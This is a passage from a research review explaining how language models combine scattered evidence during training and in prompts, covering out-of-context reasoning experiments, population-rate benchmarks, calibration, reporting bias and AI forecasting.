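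A safety concern motivated Treutlein and colleagues. If developers delete a dangerous fact from the training data, such as how to synthesize a pathogen, the model might still infer it from evidence in the remaining documents.

### Five hidden values

Each of their tasks has a hidden value, z. A function φ_T uses z to generate training documents d_1, d_2, ..., d_n, each of which is weak evidence about z. Another function, φ_E, generates test questions that a model can answer well only if it has learned z. The questions look different from the training documents, and the prompt includes none of those documents. For Tarnbridge, z would be the town's location, each document would give one distance, and a test question might ask which county the town is in.

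| Task | Hidden value | Content of one training example | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Its distance or direction from one other city | Which country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | A coin lands heads 70% of the time | One flip | Is this coin more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f(x) = x − 1 | The value of f for one x | What does f compute? |
| Mixture of Functions | The pair x − 1 and 3x | Three inputs and outputs of one of the pair, with no name | Which functions were possible? |
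| Parity Learning | Eight variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of four to six of them is odd | What is the value of this variable? |

### Naming a city from its distances

In Locations, the hidden places were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, each under a random code such as "City 50337". The researchers compared each one with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't identify a place from its neighbors. They added a random error of up to 200 km to every distance, converted half of the distances to miles and rounded them all to the nearest hundred. The examples also included compass directions, for instance that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa. Each question had five wordings, which made 25,225 examples in total, or 5,045 per place.

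They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 for one pass through this data. When asked which city a code stood for, the models named the right one 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. Another question required a further step from the city to its food. Given five dishes, one local to the city and four from nearby countries, the models gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

A model might answer "Paris" simply because Paris is famous. The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline for open questions, because it usually refuses to identify a city code it has never seen. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used shuffled prompts, asking the same question about randomly chosen codes and recording how often the model still answered "Paris". A model that always answers "Paris" scores 100% on City 50337, but its baseline is also 100%. A model that has learned the five cities but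 not which code belongs to which has a baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned models consistently beat the shuffled-prompt baseline, so they had linked particular codes to particular cities.

The models had not located the cities precisely, though. Their predicted distances to new faraway cities were off by 283 km on average, while a program with all 500 distances could place the city to within a few tens of kilometers. An error that large leaves many candidate towns, and the models seem to have answered with the most famous one. When the hidden city was Ankara in one trial, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers chose five very well-known cities for this reason. The method would probably work much worse for a town like Tarnbridge.

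### Estimating a coin's bias

A single coin flip reveals much less about a coin's bias than a single distance reveals about a location. In Coins, each model learned about four coins with neutral names such as KLS. Two were fair, one favored heads, and one favored tails. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the rest. Each coin had 1,500 training examples, each a short piece of Python code whose output depended on one flip.

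The researchers then asked whether a coin was more likely to land heads, and whether to bet 25 or 75 on it. The baseline for each question was 50%. They also asked which of the four coins to use to get heads, with a baseline of 25%. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline on questions about the direction of the bias but could not tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did very well at both.

The hardest question was whether a coin had landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling the two apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, because the share of heads in that many flips typically varies by about 4 percentage points, and the halfway mark of 75% is only 5 points from either value. All the models favored 80%, whichever coins they had trained on, so their accuracy was only a little above 50%. But models trained on the 80% coins favored it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength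 of this preference to correctly identify the training data of 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Training had therefore combined evidence from many flips, even though the models couldn't report the result accurately.

The models also learned the wrong probabilities. When they predicted single flips, as in training, they gave the 80% coin a more than 90% chance of landing on its favored side. The researchers don't know why. They suggest that earlier training on human feedback may have made the models overconfident, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

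### Functions and parities

In Functions, GPT-3.5 could write a correct Python definition of most of the simple functions, although each training example showed only one input and one output. It also learned functions that are probably rare in ordinary text, such as x + 883. Its failures were hard to predict. For example, it defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of having learned x + 5, which it often defined as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. Applying one learned function to the output of another was harder still. The models beat the baseline by only 6 points, even after training on such questions about other functions.

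In Parity Learning, GPT-3.5 assigned an average probability of 80% to the correct value of a variable, compared with 50% for guessing. This evidence of aggregation is weakened because a variable could occur twice in the same sum and cancel out. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of the examples would reduce to a single variable and directly give its value.

### Training compared with prompting

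Treutlein and colleagues tested whether the models had memorized the examples and combined them only when asked. They gave an unmodified GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the relevant examples in the prompt and had it answer without a chain of thought. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. A model that can't work out the hidden value from examples it can read is unlikely to do so from examples it has to recall, so the inference probably happened mostly during training.

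The comparison favors fine-tuning, which used thousands of examples per hidden value. But going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt barely helped, so the number of examples probably isn't the main reason fine-tuning did better. The ban on written steps matters more, because a written tally would make 200 coin flips much easier to count. The result therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning is the better way to aggregate.

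GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on. On three of the four, the two models predicted the training examples equally well, so GPT-4's advantage was in using what it had learned. However, GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at choosing between 70 and 80 heads. In a separate test on parities, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 stated the variables' values more accurately than the 70-billion-parameter version.

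### Why training can average

Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can compute an average without ever comparing two examples. Suppose a single number θ in the network determines the probability p that coin KLS lands heads:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

After each flip, let y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With the usual training objective, gradient descent changes θ by

η(y − p)

where η is a small step size. Heads raises θ by η(1 − p), and tails lowers it by ηp. If 80% of the flips are heads, the changes balance when 0.8(1 − p) = 0.2p, which gives p = 0.8. The weights keep the running tally, and each example only has to push them slightly in the right direction.

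The model can learn the hidden value for two reasons. Training rewards it for predicting each observation, and the best prediction depends on that value. The name "KLS" also appears in every example about that coin, so all the evidence affects what the model computes from the same few tokens. Similarly, in the Locations task, a model that already knows geography can predict hundreds of distances by treating City 50337 as Paris, which should be easier than learning each distance separately.

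The notices about the twenty mayors have neither feature, since none gives the total and each is about a different person. Training may still teach the model roughly how often mayors are born abroad, because that helps it guess the next birthplace, but knowing this rate is not the same as knowing how many of these twenty were born abroad.

Mixture of Functions was designed to test whether a name is necessary. Its examples never named the functions, and GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list of five, it beat the baseline but still did poorly. A name therefore seems helpful but not essential, although identifying two functions may also be harder than identifying one.

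### Where the evidence gathers

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, a model whose internals they could examine. In one experiment, they kept the weights fixed and trained only a single vector, which they added to the activations at the tokens of the code name. This worked at least as well as fine-tuning, so one vector attached to one name can summarize thousands of distances.

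*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* makes an even smaller change by training only the input vector of an invented word on terse, one-sentence answers. Adding the word to a request then produces answers of that kind.

When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of Gemma, the model almost completely failed the test questions for both tasks, but changing one well-chosen layer worked. They suspect that training all the layers allows the model to overfit, or fit the training examples in a way that doesn't carry over to other questions. The successful vectors weren't simply the difference between the model's representation of the code and its representation of the real city or function. Repeated training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function, so several solutions can fit the evidence.

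Models can also combine evidence that is spread over many names, as Mehri and Schütze (2026) show in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They taught models the emblems of places in an invented novel, such as a crab for Paris. Each continent had one animal, but they never mentioned the continents or the rule. They then asked for the emblem of a place they had left out, such as Munich. A model that had inferred the rule would answer "crab".

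Across 70 such relations and 11 models, success depended on how the model had stored the underlying fact before fine-tuning. For each relation, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's internal vector for the subject. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy correlated with success on the new relation at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they adjusted for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the subjects appeared in training text and the size of the relation. A model can therefore state a fact reliably and still be unable to use it to learn a new relation. In the emblem example, the shared feature "in Europe" seems to serve the same role as the name "KLS" does for a coin, if the model already represents that feature clearly.

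### When training learns the observations but not the hidden value

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to the averaging account. Park trained small transformers from scratch on the results of geometric calculations about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The cities appeared only as codes, and the text never gave their coordinates. A simple classifier could still recover approximate coordinates from the networks' internal vectors, so training had combined partial observations into a map.

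Park then fine-tuned a model that already had such a map to add 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Training on angles alone let the model use the new cities in other calculations too, but training on distances alone let it answer only questions about distances. Adding distances to another task often worked less well than training on that task alone. Yet distances satisfy both conditions, since each example rewards a correct prediction and each city's name stays the same. When the invented cities were in the training data from the start, the model placed them as accurately as any others.

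In Locations, training on distances did produce usable knowledge. One likely reason is that City 50337 was a new name for a place GPT-3.5 had already learned a lot about, while the Atlantic cities were new places. The compass directions in Locations may also have helped. The models differ so much in size and training that neither explanation is certain.

Even a model that has built a map may not be able to use it for a new task. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models on the same kind of data with different random starting weights and data orders. They then taught each model a new angle calculation on questions whose cities were all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on questions that mixed the two groups. The models had done almost equally well in their main training, but their accuracy on this test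 ranged from 7% to 50%. Most did well on new questions within one group, so the failure was hard to predict from ordinary test scores.

To test whether the models' internal maps were the cause, Yang and Park supplied each city's true coordinates as an extra internal signal throughout training. This raised accuracy from 17% to 90%, while consistent but wrong coordinates left it at 17%. They also trained models on data that never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations didn't merge them in any of 25 attempts, so the timing of the evidence matters as well as its amount.

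A much larger network can also build an accurate map. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined GPT2-XL after it was trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. For 99.6% of intersections, researchers could use the network's activations to detect with at least 90% accuracy whether the taxi was there. Shifting the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination usually made the network predict the correct final move, so the network was using the map. But the training data consisted entirely of routes through one street grid, which provide far more concentrated evidence than web pages that mention a town in passing.

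### From behavior back to a name

In a related problem, out-of-context abduction, a model learns descriptions in training and must later infer which one explains what it observes. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviors. The researchers then put replies in one of these styles in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

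After seeing German replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. It did so 49% of the time without seeing any replies, so the replies explain only part of that figure. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini reliably identified the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini didn't reliably identify Pangolin either.

Imran and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on replies in which a steadily rising share of words began with vowels. A model already trained on the descriptions reached a share of 50% after four rounds, compared with seven for a model that wasn't, so the descriptions seem to have made the behavior easier to learn. At first, that model also called itself Axolotl more often, but this faded in later rounds, possibly because it was forgetting the descriptions.

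The poor results on names fit the averaging account. German replies don't contain the word "Pangolin", so the model has to infer the description from the behavior and then the name from the description, or else loosely associate the behavior with the name. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, argue from tests on five models that the same tendency to associate concepts produces correct inferences when the concepts are causally related and false ones when they aren't.

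### Ordinary training text

Ordinary text rarely contains thousands of short observations about one hidden value, all under the same name. A town may appear under its name in one document and as "the town" or "our parish" in another, and most of the surrounding words have nothing to do with its location. Treutlein and colleagues think current models are unlikely to infer dangerous facts this way, because doing so would require much more complex reasoning than the tasks in their experiments.

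They also note that the variety of ordinary text might help, and Park's experiments partly support this. Models trained on several kinds of calculation formed more similar internal maps than models trained on one. A network trained only to tell whether two line segments cross couldn't learn the task, but it succeeded when the training data included any other task. Documents that mention Tarnbridge's bus routes, weather and neighbors might therefore help a model locate it better than a long list of distances would, particularly if the main training data includes them from the start.

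## Estimating how common things are in a population

There are two ways a model can know what share of 16-year-old Americans have ever used marijuana. It may have read the figure in a report and recall it as a single fact. Or it may have picked up a rate from many documents about individual teenagers, much as GPT-3.5 learned which way a coin was biased from single flips. The second way should be much harder with ordinary text, because every person has a different name and the people described aren't a random sample.

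Plečko and colleagues tested whether models know such rates by comparing the models' answers with ten large datasets about the US population. The datasets cover income, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, degrees, occupations and arrests. In each task, the model estimates a population distribution, meaning how often each value of a trait occurs in each subgroup.

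In 75 tasks, one variable defines the subgroups, as in diabetes by age or party affiliation by income, and the researchers counted answers in the survey data to get the true rates. The other 94 tasks combine two to five variables, as in home ownership by age, education, sex and race. These tasks come from four of the datasets and have only yes-or-no outcomes. For them, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the data and treated its predictions as the true rates.

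### Two ways to ask

The first method asks about one person: "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The options are A for yes and B for no. Suppose the model gives the token "A" a probability of 1% and "B" a probability of 3%, with the rest going to other tokens. The researchers ignore the rest and calculate

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03) = 25%

as the model's estimate of the share who have used marijuana. Models sometimes favor an option because of its position, so the researchers reorder the options and average the results.

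In the second method, the researchers ask the model for the probability that a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana. The model chooses among 22 options: exactly 0%, exactly 100%, and twenty ranges of five percentage points each. The researchers take the option with the highest next-token probability and use the midpoint of its range, so "0%-5%" counts as 2.5%.

The first method requires access to next-token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. A tester could instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, but even 100 repeats leave a margin of error of up to ±10 percentage points. Plečko and colleagues considered repeated questioning too expensive, so they used only the second method for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

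### How the score works

Let P be the distribution in the survey and Q the model's. The distance between them is

D(Q) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_y |P(y | x) − Q(y | x)|

For each subgroup x, this distance adds up the errors over all possible answers y, then averages those totals across subgroups, weighted by subgroup size. On a yes-or-no question, an error of 10 percentage points counts once for "yes" and once for "no", so the distance is 0.2.

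Two uninformed guesses determine what earns a score of zero. One gives every answer the same probability. The other, which applies only to yes-or-no outcomes, predicts 0% for every subgroup if the overall rate is 50% or less, and 100% otherwise. If D₀ is the smaller of their distances from the truth,

score = 100 × (1 − D(Q) / D₀)

and negative scores become zero. A model also gets 100 if its answers are so close to the survey that sampling error could explain the difference.

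Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and the true rates are 10% and 30%.

| Estimates for the two groups | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0% and 0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20% and 20% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.2 | 50 |
| 10% and 30% | 0 | 100 |

Always answering 0% is the better of the two uninformed guesses, so D₀ is 0.4. A constant guess of 20% scores 50, even though it contains no information about how the groups differ. Estimates of 20% and 40% also score 50, because they get the difference right but are each 10 points too high. You therefore can't tell from a score whether a model knows the overall rate, the differences between groups, or some of both.

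The scale can also give low scores to correct answers about rare outcomes. If 1% of every group has used some drug, the correct option in the second method is "0%-5%". That option counts as 2.5%, which is further from 1% than 0% is, so the correct answer scores zero.

### Results

With the first method, the best models averaged 22 points out of 100 on the one-variable tasks and 17 on the others. With the second, they averaged 41 and 33. Uninformed guesses would score zero, so the models contain some information about these populations, but most of their estimates are poor.

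On 63 of the multi-variable tasks, Plečko and colleagues also scored a guess that gives every subgroup the true overall rate, like the constant 20% above. This guess averaged 46 points. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better on these tasks than the open-weight models, but the researchers calculate that all the models would score close to zero if this guess were used as the zero point.

However, the constant guess had an advantage because it used the true overall rate from the survey, while the models had to know that rate themselves. A model that understood the differences between groups perfectly could still do worse than the constant guess if its estimates were all somewhat too high. The 46 points show that the models' estimates are less useful than one correct number, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use them, but not that the models know nothing about subgroups.

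Statistical theory suggests that each added variable should make the task harder. Plečko and colleagues cite a 1982 result by Charles Stone on estimating an unknown smooth function of d variables from n observations. The error of the best method shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), so halving it takes 8 times as much data with one variable and 128 times as much with five. Plečko and colleagues contrast Stone's result with a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that humanity has found a universal way to approximate distributions.

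The benchmark doesn't settle that dispute. Scores didn't clearly decline as the number of variables rose from two to five, and only three tasks used five. The average was lower on multi-variable tasks, but that may be because they all have yes-or-no outcomes, for which the zero point is stricter.

### Training on life stories

Perhaps the models' training data had included too little about representative people. To test this, the researchers sampled real respondents from two surveys, one on drug use and one on health. For each survey, they had another model write 2,500 short life stories, one per respondent, with invented names. One story describes a 22-year-old bookstore worker who has never tried marijuana, cocaine or heroin. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories, which represented individuals in the right proportions but never gave a rate.

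This helped little. When asked directly for probabilities on the one-variable drug tasks, Llama improved on 6 of 10 and Mistral on 3 of 10. On the 33 multi-variable drug tasks, both models scored zero before and after. Results on the health survey were mixed, and some scores fell.

The stories contained enough information for the simpler tasks. If a tenth of them concern one age group, those 250 people are enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about four percentage points. The models must have failed either to combine the stories or to use the combined information when answering a differently worded question. Both steps were easier with the coins, because every flip of a coin appeared under the same name.

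Two details weaken the evidence against fine-tuning. The score can't go below zero, so a model could have improved a great deal on a task while its score stayed at zero. Also, the instructions for writing the drug stories, as printed in the paper, list alcohol use twice, the second time with the value for cigarettes. If the researchers used that version, many stories contained false information about drinking.

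### Web access

Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access on eleven of the tasks where it had scored zero, and it scored zero on all eleven again. Eight of these tasks are about marijuana use, two about health insurance and one about cigarettes, so they are closer to three independent tests of whether search helps than to eleven.

It may also be hard to score above zero on these tasks. If about half of Americans have tried marijuana, always guessing 50% is nearly right, and a model has to be very accurate to beat it. Most Americans have health insurance, so always guessing 100% is hard to beat too. So GPT-4.1 could have found useful figures and still scored zero.

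### What the odds of an answer mean

A model's probability of answering "yes" about one person may not match its estimate for a group, although the benchmark's first method assumes it does. If a model estimates that most 16-year-olds have never used marijuana, "no" is the best answer about an unknown 16-year-old. A model trained to give the best answer should put nearly all its probability on "no", and could do so whether it estimated the rate of use at 5% or 40%.

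In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) described real people from US census data by ten facts, such as age and education, and asked 17 models whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They calculated a probability from the odds each model gave the two options. Separately, they asked the models to state the probability as a number.

To measure calibration, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by size and compared each group's average prediction with the share of people in it who earned that much. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the average difference was 24 percentage points when they used the odds and 5 points when they asked for a number. Asking for a number also improved calibration for most other models tuned to follow instructions, though only slightly for some, and worsened it for one, Yi 34B.

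The probabilities were inaccurate both before and after instruction tuning, but in different ways. Base models gave probabilities close to 50% for nearly everyone, while tuned models often gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, even when the description contained too few facts to justify such confidence.

These two habits, a base model hovering around 50% and a tuned model always picking the likelier answer, are almost exactly the two uninformed guesses that score zero in the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues. Low scores with the first method are therefore weak evidence about what the models know. The second method is fairer, but even its best averages were 41 and 33.

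Cruz and colleagues also found that the models were good at distinguishing higher earners from lower earners. Given one person who earned more than $50,000 and one who earned less, GPT-4o mini assigned the higher earner a greater probability of exceeding that amount 85% of the time. A simple statistical model trained on 1.5 million census records did so 79% of the time. A constant guess at the true overall rate would be perfectly calibrated but no better than chance at this comparison. So at least for income, models are better at distinguishing between people than at expressing those differences as rates.

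*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) reports that word choice and order strongly influenced models' probabilities even in very simple problems, and that the models were generally less calibrated than simple baselines.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly is not a reliable way to estimate how common something is, because a model can know the right proportions without producing answers in those proportions. For example, it may know that a coin is fair and still say "heads" nearly every time. *UnpredictaBench* (2026) therefore tests whether models can generate outputs that follow a distribution, rather than whether they can recognize or describe it.

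*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) compared 28,800 simulated responses about mental health from four models with a national health survey. The responses didn't resemble any real population. An invented patient can be believable even when the rates across a thousand of them are wrong. All four models varied their responses by demographic group. Demographic factors alone accounted for 70.3% of the variation between groups' average scores, and the choice of model alone for only 1.5%, but the same trait had different effects in different models.

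Developers also train models to avoid stereotypes, which could make them less likely to give different rates for different groups. Of the 169 tasks in the benchmark by Plečko and colleagues, 118 mention sex or race. Most models scored slightly worse on these than on the rest, but the difference was too small to explain the poor results.

### Who gets written about

Even a model that perfectly counted everything it read would get many rates wrong, because people don't write about things in proportion to how often they happen. Everyone breathes constantly, but few sentences mention it. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) uses this example to explain reporting bias, a term it takes from a 2013 paper by Gordon and Van Durme. For the same reason, documents seldom record that somebody has never used heroin.

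In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) measured how far text about illness departs from the population. They searched 1.2 trillion tokens of text, similar to what developers use for training, for mentions of 18 diseases and for words for race or ethnicity nearby.

| Group | Share of racial or ethnic terms near diseases | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|
| White | 37.7% | 57.8% |
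| Black | 45.7% | 12.1% |
| Hispanic | 7.9% | 18.7% |
| Asian | 5.6% | 5.9% |

Part of the imbalance may come from the word "black" appearing as a color. Another likely cause is that writers often mention race only when the person isn't white. Only 8% of disease mentions had any such term within 50 words, so a model can learn little about most patients from the text.

A model's outputs can differ from these proportions. When GPT-4 wrote example cases of high blood pressure, it described Black patients even more often than the text did. It also made too many tuberculosis patients Hispanic, although the text mentions Hispanic people too rarely in connection with the disease. Hansen and colleagues suggest that models may learn strong associations from a small part of the text, or reach them through related ideas such as poverty.

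In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models for the typical colors of objects. Earlier studies had found that small models exaggerate the reporting bias in text, but the results for very large models such as GPT-3 suggested that they could overcome some of it.

Colors may be an easy case, though. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, a model can learn "yellow" and "banana" separately and combine them even if captions rarely say "yellow banana". Ideas that look different in every setting, such as "before", are harder to learn, since "before a game" and "before an exam" have little in common visually. Disease rates are probably more like the hard case, because knowing the rate for one illness or group doesn't give a model the rate for another.

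Published statistics can correct the bias from unrepresentative text, since one sentence giving the national diabetes rate is more informative than thousands of anecdotes. The life stories avoided this bias because the researchers drew the people from a representative survey. The small models still learned little from them, so unrepresentative text can't be the only obstacle.

### Statistics that are hard to look up

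The models did best on data about arrests, occupations, degrees and census topics. For the first three, government websites publish the exact tables behind the questions. If published statistics help the models answer, a good score may reflect single-fact recall.

Plečko and colleagues looked for signs of memorization in two models. A model that had memorized a question and its answer should be unusually certain on the tasks where it scores well, but the researchers found no link between certainty and score. This makes it less likely that the models had seen the benchmark's questions, but does little to rule out that they had read the government tables, which contain the same numbers in a different form.

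In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this problem by using statistics that are unlikely to have been published. They filtered three datasets, on jobs, company funding and health, by up to three randomly chosen conditions and calculated an average or a share for the remaining records. One example is the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a blood mercury level within a certain range. Some of the 178 resulting statistics are well known, such as the average weight of all adults, but most involve obscure combinations of conditions.

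The models had to give a probability distribution for each statistic, with a best estimate and a range. The researchers then compared that estimate with one based on a few people, jobs or companies drawn at random from the group. Across six models, the estimates were about as accurate as those from a random sample of only five. If half of a group has some trait, the share in a sample of five is off by 19 percentage points on average.

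The estimates were more useful for some subjects than others. OpenAI's o4-mini was more accurate than five random samples on 74% of the health statistics but only 37% of the job statistics. Against 30 samples, those shares fell to 38% and 9%. On company funding, it was more accurate about half the time regardless of the number of samples, perhaps because a few enormous deals make averages from small samples unreliable.

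Even a weak estimate can help someone with very little data. When Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's estimates with five samples, the result beat the samples alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects.

Most of these statistics can't be recalled from a page, so the models must have estimated them from related knowledge, such as how weight varies with diabetes. This is closer to aggregation than reciting a government table is. But the models may be adjusting a few remembered averages rather than combining facts about many people, and none of these tests distinguishes the two. The tests also don't ask about the facts behind each estimate, so when an estimate is wrong, a tester can't check whether the model could recall those facts.

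### Newer models

The benchmark's scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and there don't seem to be published scores for newer ones. As the closest substitute, *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on 400 questions about personality traits, US health, health in various countries, and jobs.

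Gemini 3 Pro had a median error of 21% when it answered every question, and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of about 23%. These are relative errors, so an answer of 12% when the true figure is 10% is off by 20%. GPT-5.2's median error was 37% at its highest reasoning setting, hardly better than the older GPT-4.1's 39%. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by about 90%.

For a single group in which fewer than a quarter of people have a trait, a relative error of 21% would earn 79 points on the scale used by Plečko and colleagues. The best newer models would therefore probably beat the earlier averages of 41 and 33, but by less than this score suggests, because the 400 questions include quantities such as average body mass index. That average varies so little between countries that a 21% error would be large.

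Hobor and colleagues also compared the models with a constant guess of 50%. Pooled over all models, the estimates were closer to the truth than that guess on 89% of questions about shares of people with certain personality traits, but on only 61% of those about US health. For conditions that affect fewer than 20% of people, the models' estimates were closer 97.5% of the time, but this is a weak test because any estimate under 50% beats a guess of 50% when the truth is below 20%.

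On the US health questions, the models' median estimate was 18%, while the median true rate was 40%. When more than half of people had a condition, the models beat the constant guess only 58% of the time. The low estimates fit the breathing example, since people have little reason to write about a health problem that most of their readers share. Another possible explanation is that the models tend to give a low number when asked about any illness.

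Extra reasoning made no consistent difference across the models, although GPT-5.2 improved when moved from the lowest reasoning setting to the middle one. Reasoning helps models recall single facts they have stored, so this result suggests that many of the rates aren't stored in a form that reasoning could retrieve.

The models were also far too confident. The range they gave for each answer was supposed to contain the truth 95% of the time but did so only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and setting. The researchers largely fixed this by checking 30% of the answers against the real data and widening the remaining ranges accordingly. This correction requires real data on similar questions, which people who ask a model for an estimate may not have.

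Web search made the estimates worse overall in a small trial with four models. Gemini 3 Pro's median error rose by 77% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 140%. GPT-5.2 seemed to benefit, but the sample was too small to be sure. A search may return a figure for the wrong year, age range or definition, and the model may replace a good estimate with it. These results and GPT-4.1's eleven zeros suggest that a search tool alone doesn't make a model good at estimating rates.

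A model can also estimate rates from text in its prompt. *Beyond Facts* (2026) gives models YouTube comments about films and music released after their training and has them estimate how common various opinions are among the comments. This tests reading and counting, and a model could do well without knowing anything about a real population.

### Forecasting with tools

These results seem to clash with how well AI now forecasts events. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, far too little to rule out chance. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots individually.

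The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from another regular comparison. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events.

Forecasting bots, however, do a different job from the model in the main test by Plečko and colleagues. That model had no sources and had to answer with a single letter, whereas a bot that can look up how often something has happened doesn't need the rate in its weights. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, describes forecasting bots as usually specialized systems that guide a model through research, although he puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model with different search setups, and their scores were close.

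The scores also mean different things, because a survey gives a true rate to compare each estimate with, while an event either happens or doesn't, so no one can check whether 70% was the right probability for it. As *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out, even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise, so forecasters can only be ranked against each other. The near tie on Metaculus therefore shows that bots with search are about as good as very skilled people at predicting events, but it is little evidence of whether a model recalls how common diabetes is among 45-year-old women.

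Alexander thinks it is still unclear how well the bots' success will carry over to other kinds of forecasts, such as conditional ones. For example, a rate isn't enough to forecast how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, because the forecast is about one event's effect on another.

### From rates to causes

Plečko and colleagues argue that lacking information about rates also limits what a model can infer about causes. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-layer hierarchy. The first layer covers what we observe, such as how many people who take vitamin pills are healthy. The second covers interventions, such as how many people would be healthy if everyone took the pills. The third covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a particular healthy person would have become ill without them.

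Vitamin takers may be healthier because they are richer, so their observed rate of good health can't show whether vitamins improve health without further assumptions. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, by Elias Bareinboim and others, makes this precise. Plečko, Bareinboim and their colleagues add that even with correct assumptions about what causes what, nobody can calculate the size of an effect without the observed rates. They conclude that if a language model's rates differ from the real ones, its answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be valid.

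The conclusion is correct but weaker than it sounds. No survey matches the true rates exactly either, so the same argument would deny guarantees to every statistician. In practice, small errors often do limited damage. Suppose wealth, z, is the only thing that distorts the comparison. The effect of the pills on the share of healthy people is then

effect = Σ_z P(z) × [P(healthy | pills, z) − P(healthy | no pills, z)]

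If the shares P(z) are right and each of the other rates is off by at most e, the effect is off by at most 2e. Errors of two percentage points in each rate could therefore change the estimated effect by up to four points, which matters if the true effect is three points but not if it is thirty.

Other methods are more sensitive to errors in a model's estimates. Researchers often weight each person by one divided by the probability that someone like them would receive the treatment. If the true probability is 5% and a model estimates 10%, this five-point error halves the weight from 20 to 10. Plečko and colleagues are right to warn against taking such probabilities from a model's memory.

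They also question recent proposals to use language models to get more information from randomized experiments, but the argument applies less there. In an experiment, the researchers set the probability of treatment, so they know it exactly. Standard adjustment methods then give valid results even if a model predicts people's outcomes badly, and the bad predictions only make the estimate less precise.

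The argument also doesn't cover causal facts that a model has read. A model can recall that smoking causes lung cancer even if it can't estimate how many people smoke. The benchmark has no questions about causes, so it doesn't test how much a model's poor estimates of rates harm its causal answers.

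## Aggregating over a long text in the prompt

If a prompt contains all twenty notices about the mayors, the model doesn't need to remember anything about them. When it miscounts the mayors born abroad, it must have missed a notice, misjudged a birthplace or added incorrectly. With thousands of notices, it may also reach its length limit before it answers, or decline to try.

### Finding a planted sentence

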